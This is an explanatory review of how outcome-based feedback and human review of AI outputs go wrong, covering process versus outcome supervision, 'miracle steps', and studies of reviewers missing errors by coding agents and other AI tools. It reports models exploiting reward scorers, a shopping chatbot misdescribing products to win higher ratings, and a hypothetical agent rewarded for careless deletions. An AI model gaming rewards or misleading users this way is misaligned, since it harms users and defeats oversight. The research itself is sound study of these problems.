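Outcome bias may not affect every kind of judgement. *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* tested whether chance outcomes change how ethical a decision seems, and its main analysis did not reproduce the original result.

### When a result is good evidence

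The main objection to this research is that people may be drawing a reasonable inference from the outcome. *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* (Kneer and Skoczen, 2022) reports ten experiments with 2,043 participants. People who learned of a harmful outcome judged that harm had been more probable, and therefore saw more negligence and blame. Nobes (2023) likewise traces most of the effect on blame to perceived negligence, and discusses two explanations. One is hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened. The other is rational updating, in which someone who did not know how dangerous an action was learns about the danger when it causes harm.

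Baron and Hershey had already allowed for results as evidence where the judge lacks the decision-maker's information, and in 1992 they criticised other research on judging by outcomes for failing to establish that it was a bias at all. Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, replied that researchers can study how people use outcomes without settling that question. For training data it does need settling, and probability theory gives a test:

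new odds of a sound method to a flawed one = old odds × (chance of this result with the sound method / chance of this result with the flawed one).

If a good method and a bad one produce a result equally often, that result is no evidence of which method was used. In the bypass case, a physician who weighed the risks and one who tossed a coin both lose 8% of the patients they send to surgery, so a death does not help us tell them apart. Results are stronger evidence when good and bad methods lead to clearly different outcomes, and when we can look at many separate decisions made by the same method.

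### A method that is right 70% of the time

Return to the model that reads emissions tables. Suppose it always takes the number in the right-hand column and explains that the latest figure is the last one. On the Jelmoli table this gives 533, the right answer for 2020. Suppose also that 70% of companies put the latest year on the right and the rest put it on the left. A sound method reads the column headings, but misreads a digit now and then and is right 95% of the time with either layout. A reviewer who checks only the final number would approve these answers:

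| Method | Latest year on the right (700 tables) | Latest year on the left (300 tables) | All 1,000 tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the right-hand column | 700 | 0 | 700 |
| Read the headings | 665 | 285 | 950 |

The reviewer approves the flawed method's answers 70% of the time, although its reasoning is wrong every time. If the firm trains the next model on the 700 approved explanations, every example will train it to use the shortcut, and the reviewer will have removed only the 300 cases that would have exposed the flaw.

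One right answer is weak evidence of which method produced it. If we start by thinking the sound method and the shortcut equally likely, a right answer raises the odds that the method is sound to 0.95/0.70, or 1.36 to 1, which is a 58% chance. A wrong answer is stronger evidence and would lower the chance from 50% to 14%. Ten right answers in a row raise the odds to about 21 to 1, but only if the tables come from different companies. If they all came from one company that always puts the latest year on the right, the shortcut would also get all ten right.

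Training on results can still favour the sound method, because careful reading earns 950 approvals and the shortcut earns 700. But this depends on the mix of tables. Where the latest year is on the right, the shortcut scores 100% and careful reading scores 95%, so a firm would reward the shortcut more if over 95% of the tables it happened to collect had this layout.

The same problem arises with risky actions, where mistakes can do more harm. Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, has to free disk space. It can delete a folder immediately or first check whether anything uses it, and an unchecked deletion destroys something important one time in fifty. A reviewer who looks at 20 unchecked deletions has a 67% chance (0.98 to the power 20) of seeing no harm, and in that case would record all 20 as good.

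Suppose the developer gives 1 point for a harmless run and 0 for a harmful one, and deducts a little for time spent checking. The careless agent averages 0.98. If the deduction is more than 0.02, the careless agent scores higher in training than one that checks, no matter how much the lost folder was worth to its owner.

### Rewarding results or rewarding steps

A reviewer who read the explanation about the right-hand column could reject it all 1,000 times. Researchers call this kind of step-by-step feedback process supervision, and they call feedback on the final result outcome supervision. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) made the first thorough comparison of the two for language models in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, using school maths problems. They trained one model to imitate solutions written by people, a form of process supervision. They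 trained another on those of its own solutions that reached the right answer.

Each model then generated 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose one. The reward model in this comparison was trained only on whether final answers were right. Human annotators looked for errors in the steps of solutions with correct answers.

| Trained on | Solution chosen by | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a flawed step |
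|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Own solutions with right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | Reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Own solutions with right answers | Reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |

The two kinds of training look almost equal to anyone who checks only the answers, but they differ in the steps. The annotators often disagreed, and the figures in the last column are rough. One flawed solution calculates how many face masks a man uses in two days. It correctly finds that he uses six a day, then doubles this because "there are 2 days in a day", and gets the right answer, 12.

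Feedback on results did teach the models something about reasoning. The reward model's predictions matched the human labels for steps 85% of the time, but matched the final-answer labels it had learned from only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step was easier for it than working out the answer. When they also used a reward model of this kind to train the second model, the share of right answers with flawed steps fell from 12.4% to 5.5%.

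They caution that maths may be unusually favourable, since a wrong step there seldom leads to a right answer. In general, they advise using outcome feedback where success can be measured reliably and completely, and process feedback elsewhere. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards a model only for predicting whether a solution's final answer is right, and the model becomes better at judging the individual steps. This works when the validity of the steps determines the outcome.

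In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) tried process supervision on a larger scale at OpenAI. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to harder maths problems. The researchers trained one reward model on these labels and another on final answers, then used each to choose the best of 100 solutions to each question from recent maths and science exams. The solutions chosen with the step-trained model were right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the other.

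The two reward models had been trained on different sets of solutions, so the team also ran a controlled comparison with smaller models. They labelled the same solutions in three ways: step by step using the large step-trained model, as whole solutions using that same model, and by checking final answers against an answer key. Training on the step labels worked best, followed by the large model's whole-solution labels and then the answer-key labels. Lightman and colleagues attribute the gap between the last two to solutions that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning, which count as correct under the answer key.

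The people who labelled the steps could see the correct final answer, so outcome bias could affect their labels. But the team had selected convincing solutions with wrong answers, and only about 14% of the labelled solutions reached the correct answer. A labeller who knows that an answer is wrong has a reason to keep looking for the mistake.

### Miracle steps

The problem persists in more capable models. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied a small model trained only on final answers. They sorted the flaws in solutions that reached the correct answer into six types. One type is numerical coincidence, such as cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4. Another is generalising from a few cases without a proof. In a "miracle step", the model writes down the correct result after a derivation that does not lead to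 it.

The researchers suspected that the model had memorised some answers, so they made it answer without working. For problems with miracle steps, the right answer was among its 64 most likely responses 83% of the time, compared with 63% for problems with other flaws. This is consistent with memorisation but does not prove it. If the model does recall the answer, rewarding the final number reinforces the recall and does not fix the broken derivation.

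They also tested leading models of the time on 32 questions where the small model's correct answers had all come from flawed reasoning. Four of GPT-5's 29 correct answers rested on flawed reasoning, as did 12 of the 25 from o4-mini, another OpenAI model. The researchers picked the questions for this weakness, so the rates on ordinary questions are probably lower.

Mang and colleagues then replaced the final-answer reward with a score from 0 to 10, based on a checklist written for each problem. Miracle steps fell by 71%, from 175 to 50. On a set of competition problems, the model solved 62.6% with sound reasoning at least once in 1,024 attempts, up from 26.7%. Harmless slips became more common, probably because the solutions were more detailed. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro both wrote the checklists and judged the reasoning, which is a weakness in the design, although its verdicts agreed well with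 those of human experts and did not favor the new model.

Step-by-step scoring depends on how accurate the scorer is. On a measure of how well a scorer spots flawed solutions, where 1 is perfect, the checklist method reached 0.69 and an existing step-level reward model reached 0.38. Of the solutions with the top checklist score, 17.6% were still flawed. *VeriGate* (2026) adds that a model trained directly on step scores can learn to exploit the scorer's quirks without reasoning any better.

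*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes replacing the learned scorer with automatic checks based on the output type that each step declares. Flattery can't influence these checks, but a check that only requires a number would accept both 869 and 533. The paper also notes that it is often unclear whether a single action by an agent is correct, so developers have to estimate this from eventual outcomes. Step labels made this way can again give credit to the lucky deletion.

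### Learning the consequences

Sometimes a rater judges better after seeing the result. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied chatbots that advise shoppers. The chatbot can see each product's features but the customer can't. A customer who needs an 8K television may give a high rating when the chatbot says one is available, then discover that it isn't. Training on immediate ratings rewards the chatbot for raising expectations.

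Their method delays the rating until the customer has decided whether to buy and a language model has simulated what happens next. The simulation does not depend on what the chatbot said, so misdescribing the product does not earn the chatbot a higher rating. For training, the researchers used another language model in place of human raters. They then recruited 200 people to shop with the chatbots' help. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, rated the service again and chose whether to return the item.

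| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated results |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the result | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit to the shopper (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots about equally until they learned what they had bought. The human study therefore supports the trained model, but it does not test how well real people's delayed ratings would work as training data.

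This finding is compatible with outcome bias, because the result gave shoppers information that the chatbot had from the start and they did not. If the chatbot said a product had a feature and it didn't, that is strong evidence of bad advice. But a sound tip about a risky investment can lose money, so judging it by a single real result would reward luck, as with the roulette wheel. Simulation could help there by drawing many possible results for the same advice and averaging the ratings, provided that the simulated odds are realistic. Hindsight can also miss bad advice, because participants who bought nothing received no further information and could not discover that the chatbot's advice had put them off a good purchase.

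## How often do people accept wrong machine answers?

Statistics Sweden expected its checkers to miss half of the wrong census codes they saw. People who check machine outputs often do worse. In the experiments that allow a comparison, they reach the right answer in between a fifth and three quarters of the cases where the machine is wrong. The rate depends so much on the task that no single figure can describe human review in general. In one study of a coding agent, people fixed 8% of the planted defects on one task and 75% on another.

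A catch rate needs to be read alongside the false-alarm rate and how well the same people would have done without the machine. Many studies measure only one of these.

### Errors the reviewer could have found

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people who knew at least basic Python to oversee a coding agent. Each person worked through two rounds of three short tasks. In each round, the agent wrote correct code for one task, code that failed a set of automatic checks for another, and code with a silent defect for the remaining one, which passed the checks but broke one of the task's requirements. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions. They could read the code, run it on their own examples or question the agent.

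The programmers fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often used AI agents did no better than people who rarely did.

One task asked for a program that adds up a customer's charges and subtracts refunds, and the planted defect ignored the refunds. Running the supplied example again would not necessarily expose this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. The researchers traced how far each of the 71 attempts got towards a test of that kind:

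| Stage reached | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the automatic checks | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without a targeted check. Nearly everyone checked something, so a log of their activity would have looked like diligent review. More attempts failed because the participant checked nothing relevant to the defect than at any other stage. In five attempts, the participant had proof of the defect on the screen but misread it. Asking participants how sure they were would not have helped either, because they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 on 34 of the 43 tasks where they left the defect in place.

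The share of defects fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Participants had practised by then, but they had also seen the results of their first three tasks, and one participant concluded that "there might be a trap in the questions". The first-round figure is probably the better guide to how people perform when they don't expect a trap.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) studied people supervising an agent that operates a computer, with no planted errors. The person and the agent together ended with a wrong result in one of nine attempts at the first task, five of ten at the second and ten of twelve at the third. These figures leave out errors that people corrected along the way, so they don't show the share of errors that people caught. Participants also changed their minds about what a correct result would be as they worked.

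Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave 1,339 Greek teachers a much easier check. Each teacher saw a pupil's exercise with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10 and a list of which of the pupil's five answers were correct, so they only had to count. The list showed four correct answers for some teachers and one for the others, so the right mark was either 8 or 2. The researchers attributed the proposed mark at random to a colleague or to an AI. They then measured how far each teacher's own mark was from the right one, so a teacher who kept the 5 would be 3 points out.

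| Proposed mark of 5 | Average error, credited to a colleague | Average error, credited to an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (right mark 8) | 1.39 | 1.59 |
| Too lenient (right mark 2) | 1.94 | 1.82 |

After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the AI label made the remaining error 0.30 points, or 22%, larger when the mark was too harsh. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no reliable difference. The teachers also missed much of their colleagues' errors, although the paper's title emphasizes AI. Roughly half or more of the original 3-point error remained in all four groups.

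Some of that may be kindness, since several teachers commented that they take illness, learning difficulties or a pupil's home life into account. A teacher who does this might not give anyone a 2. No group marked the exercise without seeing a proposed mark, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the proposed 5 from the teachers' generosity.

In the experiments in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, participants classified images by their proportions of dark and light cells, either alone or with advice from an AI. The AI gave bad advice on images with a 40/60 split, and people who had the advice made more errors on those images than people who worked alone. Hardly anyone in either group misclassified the clearer images, so the task was easy and the advice must have caused the extra errors.

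People who know that a system makes mistakes do not always catch them. In a related experiment, reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, 82% of the participants who received no warning said they had noticed errors in the AI's advice. Those who accepted more of the bad advice also tended to rate the AI as more helpful.

### Answers the reviewer has to take on trust

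Reviewers who lack the expertise to work out an answer themselves have less basis for judging the machine's. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran two studies with two-choice questions about contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants knew that the model was right "most of the time, but not all of the time", which is roughly what most users of AI know.

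In the first study, 192 people answered four questions each. For each question, they answered alone, discussed it with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, and then gave a final answer. The model had answered exactly three of each participant's four questions correctly (75%) when the researchers asked it directly. Participants were right 55% of the time alone and 71% after the discussion.

The model was wrong on 192 of the 768 questions, and people still answered 72 of those correctly, a catch rate of 38%. They answered 71% of all the questions correctly, or about 545, so the other 473 correct answers came from the 576 questions the model got right. People therefore rejected about 103 of the model's correct answers, or 18%. They gained 72 correct answers by disagreeing with the model and lost about 103, which accounts for the drop in accuracy from 75% to 71%.

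The 38% figure overstates how often people resisted the model's errors. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation, so the participant no longer had an error to resist. In 40 others, participants did some investigating of their own, by drawing out contradictions or piecing together what the model told them.

Haste cannot explain the results of the second study, which paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. They first saw a written answer from GPT-4, a stronger model, which was again right 75% of the time. Half of them also received a list of points to research, written by the same model. The freelancers were right 73% of the time with the list and 74% without it, about the same as if they had accepted every answer unread.

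Doing their own research made participants more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong, though the increase was smaller than when it was right. A shorter account of the work, *Confirmation Bias* (2026), quotes a participant who found "no information which specifically disputed the answer" and concluded that the AI must be correct. This is weak evidence when a layperson is reading about surgery, because they would often miss a contradiction even if one existed.

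Recchia and colleagues also reexamined an earlier, more hopeful experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people talking to a model did better than either the people or the model alone. On factual questions, the successful conversations tended to be shorter. People probably relied on their own answer when they knew it and deferred to the model when they did not. That raises accuracy without anyone detecting a flaw in the model's reasoning, and the benefit shrinks as models become able to answer the questions their reviewers can.

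How the machine presents its answer also matters. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) had 450 people in Germany report illegal posts on a mock social network and choose the law each post broke. A third worked unaided, a third saw a single suggested law with a reason, and a third saw arguments for and against several laws. Everyone who had help got good help on one illegal post and bad help on another. The table gives the share who chose the right law.

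| Type of help | Help was right | Help was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Single suggestion | 87% | 46% |
| Arguments for and against | 82% | 74% |

Wrong suggestions did the most damage when they pointed to a closely related law, such as incitement to crime instead of incitement to hatred. Irrelevant suggestions did the least. Between 95% and 100% of the participants who received an irrelevant suggestion "misrouted" the post, meaning that they did not select an option for out-of-scope content. This does not show that nearly all of them followed the suggestion. Sekwenz and colleagues attribute the high rate to a limitation of the measure or the interface.

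### Radiologists

Experienced people are less likely to accept wrong machine answers, but they still accept some. In a 2023 study in *Radiology*, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer, with suggestions they were told came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the right rating 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

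*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, although people have often cited the study as proof that doctors defer to machines. The experiment varied what the radiologists could see. AI predictions did not improve their performance on average, whereas background information about the case did. The radiologists also treated the predictions as independent of their own information, when the two overlap.

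A hospital that relied only on the first study might train its radiologists to be more sceptical and so worsen the second problem. Neither result is enough to predict how a particular department will behave with a particular system.

### Faces and fingerprints

Police forces use software that searches large databases for a fingerprint or a face and returns a ranked list of candidates. A person then decides whether any of them is a match. In 2012 Dror and colleagues tested whether the ranking sways that decision. They inserted 3,680 lists into the normal casework of 23 fingerprint examiners and varied the position of the true match. The position affected how often examiners wrongly ruled out the match or called it inconclusive. False identifications were more common near the top of the list, and examiners made them even when the true match was further down. Because the lists arrived as ordinary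 work, this result is less open to the objection that people behave differently in a laboratory.

In a 2020 experiment by Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 376 volunteers rated how similar two faces were. Some first saw a decision that the faces did or did not match, which moved their ratings by about one step on the scale. The effect was the same whether they believed a computer or a person had made the decision, although they trusted people less than computers at this task.

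In signal detection terms, the verdict shifted the volunteers' threshold for calling a pair a match but did not change their ability to tell matching pairs from non-matching ones. A "match" verdict therefore leads people to accept more true matches and more false ones. If the software is usually right, this can raise overall accuracy even though people catch a smaller share of its errors.

### Labels with no right answer

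Some labelling tasks have no ground truth. Two people can reasonably disagree about the tone of a message, and developers may want to record that disagreement. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara studied such tasks in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, a 2025 experiment with 410 annotators and more than 7,000 labels. Suggestions from a language model made the annotators more confident but not faster. The annotators adopted many of the suggestions, and the distribution of their labels differed from that of people working unaided.

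These labels distort the dataset as a whole by recording the model's tendencies as human opinion, even though no one can call any individual label a missed error. When the researchers used the assisted labels to score language models, the models appeared to perform better.

### Comparing the rates

The following experiments report enough data to compare. For tasks with only two possible answers, the third column is the catch rate. For the mammograms and the illegal posts, the catch rate may be higher than the figure shown, because a person can reject a wrong suggestion and then choose a different wrong answer.

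| Task | Share of outputs wrong | Person right when machine wrong | Person right when machine right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms, least to most experienced readers | 12 of 40 | 20–46% | 80–82% |
| Law, medicine and Lojban (Recchia and colleagues, first study) | 25% | 38% | about 82% |
| Silent defects in code (Dissanayake and colleagues) | 33%, plus 33% with visible failures | 39% | not reported |
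| Illegal posts, single suggestion (Sekwenz and colleagues) | 50% | 46% | 87% |
| Illegal posts, arguments for and against (Sekwenz and colleagues) | 50% | 74% | 82% |

The timed readers in the study by Wen and colleagues had catch rates between 30% and 59%, which fall in the same range. But the rows differ in difficulty, time, pay and expertise, so we can't conclude from the table that programmers are better reviewers than radiologists.

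In all these experiments, the machine was wrong far more often than an organisation would tolerate in most working systems, and every mark the Greek teachers saw was wrong. Researchers use high error rates so that participants see enough errors to study. If the model in Recchia and colleagues' first study had been wrong 1% of the time, all 192 participants together would have seen about eight errors.

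High error rates may keep people alert. In the coding study, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so this is weak evidence. If the pattern holds up, reviewers who see long runs of good outputs will catch fewer errors than these experiments suggest. Higher stakes could have the opposite effect, since one participant in the same study said that the tasks felt unimportant and that they would have checked a serious one more.

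The error rate also determines whether review is worth having. On a two-answer task, let e again be the share of machine answers that are wrong, c the catch rate and f the false-alarm rate. Review improves accuracy only if

e × c > (1 − e) × f,

that is, if reviewers correct more answers than they spoil. With the rates from the first Recchia study, 38% and 18%, the model would have to be wrong about a third of the time before review paid off. It was wrong a quarter of the time. This assumes that people would reject answers at the same rates whatever the model's accuracy, which is doubtful, since people who expect fewer errors will probably reject less.

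A similar calculation for illegal posts suggests that the better kind of help depends on how often the help is right. In the experiment it was right half the time, and 78% of reports were correct with the arguments for and against, compared with 66% with the single suggestion. The single suggestion would do better if the help were right more than about 86% of the time. At 95%, 85% of reports would be correct with the single suggestion and 82% with the arguments. That advantage depends on the gap between 87% and 82% in the earlier table, which could be due to chance.

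Whether assistance counts as a success depends on what it is compared with. People in Recchia and colleagues' first study scored 16 percentage points higher with the model's help than without it, but still 4 points lower than the model alone. They cite a review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. When people alone were better than the AI, the combination beat both. Someone deciding a case may care most about the improvement over working alone. A firm collecting training data should compare the reviewed labels with the model's raw answers, and by that standard the people in Recchia and colleagues' first study made the data slightly worse.

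It is harder to calculate how often people accept wrong answers from records of ordinary work. *SWE-chat* (2026) analyses how real users work with coding agents. In 41% of cases, the agent wrote more than 99% of the code the user committed. Agents rarely signalled uncertainty, and users typically caught errors only when they inspected the output. An automatic scanner found that code written almost entirely by agents introduced security weaknesses at about 3.8 times the rate of code written by people alone. These figures don't give a catch rate, because nobody knows how many errors the users accepted without noticing.

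## Why do reviewers accept errors, and which changes to the task help?

A reviewer may accept a wrong output because they did not look closely, did not know what would count as wrong, or found rejecting it too much trouble. Beck and colleagues designed the emissions experiment with the Jelmoli table to test causes like these. They recruited 2,784 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that offers paid research tasks. After a tutorial and two worked examples, each person checked ten tables. The researchers told participants that an AI had proposed the figures, but they had written the figures by hand to control which ones were wrong.

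The researchers varied three things at random, which gave eight groups:

- Some participants had to type the correct value whenever they clicked "incorrect", while others only had to click.
- The first three proposals were either all right or all wrong.
- Half the participants could earn a bonus of £0.75, on top of a fee of £1.95, by finishing among the most accurate 10%.

Everyone then saw the same seven proposals, four wrong and three right, and only these counted towards the results. No group worked without proposals, so the experiment compares ways of reviewing and can't show how much the proposals influenced people.

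### Four explanations from the census office

The hypotheses came from work on dependent verification by Lyberg and colleagues, who used four principles from social psychology to explain why clerks leave wrong codes in place. People try to save mental effort, so they may accept a suggestion without evaluating it. They rely on rules of thumb, such as judging a system by its first few outputs. Liking or trusting a source can override their reasoning. They also expect a system to behave logically, so a reviewer who sees 869 proposed for 2020 may suppose the system is following a rule they have missed.

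Beck and colleagues tested the first three principles with the typing requirement, the early errors and a survey of attitudes to AI. They did not test the fourth, because they could not observe what participants expected of the system. They used the bonus to test whether money would discourage shortcuts in general.

The effort of typing a value had a modest effect. Participants who had to do so rejected fewer proposals, so they missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared after statistical adjustment. In signal detection terms, they seem to have had a higher threshold for rejecting proposals but about the same ability to tell correct proposals from incorrect ones.

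The effect of the typing requirement on accuracy depends on the proportion of proposals that are wrong. With four wrong proposals and three right ones, accuracy stays level only if the false-alarm rate falls by a third more than the catch rate does. If the two rates shifted in the same way on a dataset with 5% errors, the requirement would make the finished labels more accurate, because the avoided false alarms would far outnumber the extra misses. But the extra misses would all be the model's own mistakes, the errors a developer most needs to keep out of the next model's training data.

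The early errors made no meaningful difference. Participants may have judged each table separately, or arrived with beliefs about AI that three tables could not change. Some may never have noticed the early errors, and so had no reason to distrust the system.

The bonus made no meaningful difference either. It was small. A participant with an average chance of winning could expect 7.5 pence, about 4% of the fee. Participants may also have been trying hard already. After the first three tables, they typically spent 48 seconds on each, and some wrote to the researchers to say they cared about the task.

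Attitudes to AI and automation had the clearest effect. People with favourable attitudes missed more errors, and attitudes predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did.

Review time was a poor indicator of missed errors. Participants spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong proposals and 55 on right ones, and their average time was the same whether their verdict was correct or mistaken. A firm that searched its logs for quick clicks would have found few of the errors these participants missed.

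### Errors that trying harder won't find

The kind of error made far more difference than the typing requirement or the bonus did. The researchers copied four kinds of mistake that language models had made on real reports: misspelt or invented numbers, values from the wrong year, values from the wrong scope, and values that broke the rules for what counts as a company's emissions. The last column of this table assumes a model that makes 100 errors in each row.

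| Error in the proposal | Catch rate | Errors left after review |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelt digits | 82% | 18 |
| Value from the wrong cell (year or scope) | about 77% | 23 |
| Value that breaks the definition | 31% | 69 |

A reviewer can catch the first two kinds by comparing the proposal with the table. To catch the third kind, the reviewer has to understand the rules. The researchers explained these in the tutorial and repeated them at the bottom of every screen, but that was evidently not enough. Each rate comes from very few tables, so the 31% may reflect one confusing report as much as definitions in general.

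Review of this kind changes which errors remain as well as how many. In the example, errors of definition make up a third of the model's mistakes before review and 63% afterwards. Reviewers would thus remove most of the simple slips but leave most of the errors of definition in the data used to train the next model. Beck and colleagues add that this may favour companies that report their emissions unclearly or misleadingly.

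Lack of knowledge also causes false alarms. The proposal for BlackBerry was correct, but participants had to know the difference between two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity to see this, and only 21% judged it correctly. Bonuses and warnings to be careful are unlikely to help with tables like this one, which need a reviewer who understands emissions accounting.

### When rejecting takes more work than accepting

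The typing requirement is an instance of a common design, in which accepting takes one click and rejecting takes a click and some further work. A small calculation shows how that alters decisions. Suppose a reviewer thinks, after a first look, that an output has a chance q of being wrong, and suppose a correct verdict is worth 1 to them. Rejecting is then worth q and accepting is worth 1 − q, so they should reject when q is above 50%. If rejecting also costs extra work, which they value at r, they should reject only when

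q − r > 1 − q, or q > (1 + r) / 2.

When r is 0.4, the threshold rises from 50% to 70%. The reviewer now accepts outputs they think are 60% likely to be wrong, without being careless or trusting the machine too much.

In immigration enforcement, the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend cases and actions for officials to consider. The campaign group Privacy International obtained internal documents after a year of freedom of information requests. According to the group's *Automating the hostile environment*, officials must explain rejecting a recommendation but not accepting one. They also have longer to reverse a rejection than an acceptance. The group fears that officials with targets and backlogs will approve recommendations without much thought, in cases that may involve bail conditions or deportation.

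The government's reply appears in *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2024), a ruling by the Information Commissioner's Office on what the Home Office had to disclose. The Home Office said it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations and sets no targets for how many they accept or reject. It said the tool only suggests which case to progress next, never whether to grant an application or bail. Accepting a recommendation doesn't trigger the action, because an official still has to enter it in another system.

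The Commissioner accepted this account, but he was deciding whether the ministry could withhold information and did not examine how well officials review recommendations. The demand for explanations remains unequal, although the reply complicates the comparison because an official who accepts a recommendation also has more work to do, later and elsewhere. Without figures on how many recommendations officials accept, and how many of those were wrong, outsiders cannot tell whether the design leads to rubber-stamping. The Home Office also says that the tool "is not trained", so officials' decisions would not feed back into it as training data. *Automated Discrimination*, a report for the Open Rights Group (Chiusi, 2026), still lists IPIC among the systems on trial or in use in October 2026.

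Asking people why they reject outputs helps an organisation fix the system. It could ask for a reason for both acceptances and rejections, or for a random sample of both, which would take less work. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group only judge the outputs and another correct those the first group rejects. The first group can then reject readily, because a false alarm only leads to a second look, while a missed error still enters the dataset.

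### Why rare errors are easier to miss

People are more likely to miss an error when errors are rare, as they usually are in working systems. The evidence comes mainly from studies of visual search, in which people say whether a target is present among other objects. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools in cluttered pictures. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

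Reviewers accept errors partly because people stop looking sooner when they seldom find anything. A suspicious sign is also weaker evidence of an error when errors are rare. Suppose a reviewer notices something odd that is ten times as common in wrong outputs as in right ones. If half of all outputs are wrong, the odds that this one is wrong are 10 to 1, a probability of about 91%. If one in a hundred is wrong, the odds are 10 to 99, or about 9%, and a reviewer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should accept the output. Minimizing the number of mistakes makes sense when misses and false alarms do equal harm, but it is a poor policy where a miss is much worse, as in cancer screening.

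Follow-up experiments by Wolfe and colleagues in 2007 supported this second cause. When targets were rare, people became less willing to report one but were about as able as before to tell targets from other objects. Several attempts to correct their threshold failed, but short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback worked. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found a simpler cause. Many of the misses in their task were hasty key presses, and most of the effect vanished when people could take back their last answer. An "undo" button is therefore an easy precaution, though it can't help people who never saw the target.

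The effect also occurs among experts at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough to keep cancer rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same cases in a session where half the patients had cancer, they missed 12%.

Reviewers can thus miss a larger share of errors when a model makes fewer of them, although the data still improves. At the miss rates from the first of these experiments, reviewers of 1,000 outputs would miss 16 of 100 errors if the model's error rate were 10%, and 3 of 10 if it were 1%. The errors left after review would fall to about a fifth, while the model's errors would fall to a tenth. People in that experiment searched pictures, and a reviewer who knows which cell of a table to check may be less affected.

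### Judging first

If the machine's answer sways reviewers, one remedy is to show it only after they have recorded their own. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared the two orders with 19 veterinary radiologists who read X-rays with the help of an AI tool. Those who gave a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often, both when it was right and when it was wrong, so judging first made them more independent but no better at telling good advice from bad. They took no longer, but they found the AI less useful and were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it.

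In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, participants also answered alone first but still missed most of the model's errors. Their own answers had been little better than guesses, so most had no firm judgement to defend.

As a precaution, some organisations have people decide before anyone considers a model's output. *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) describes this practice at the language-learning company Duolingo, where annotators label short sentences by what they reveal about the speaker. "My wife is smart", for instance, suggests an adult. A senior expert then examines some of the cases where the model and annotator disagree, along with a random sample of the rest, and keeps the annotator's label unless there is clear evidence against it. The model helps to find doubtful labels but does not suggest what the label should be.

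Hiding the machine's answer can also waste good advice. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (Beck, Lee and colleagues, 2021), 21 students sorted tweets by their attitude to government measures. On tweets that experts had already labelled, students without suggestions were right 71% of the time, while two groups with suggestions from a model were right 91% and 83% of the time.

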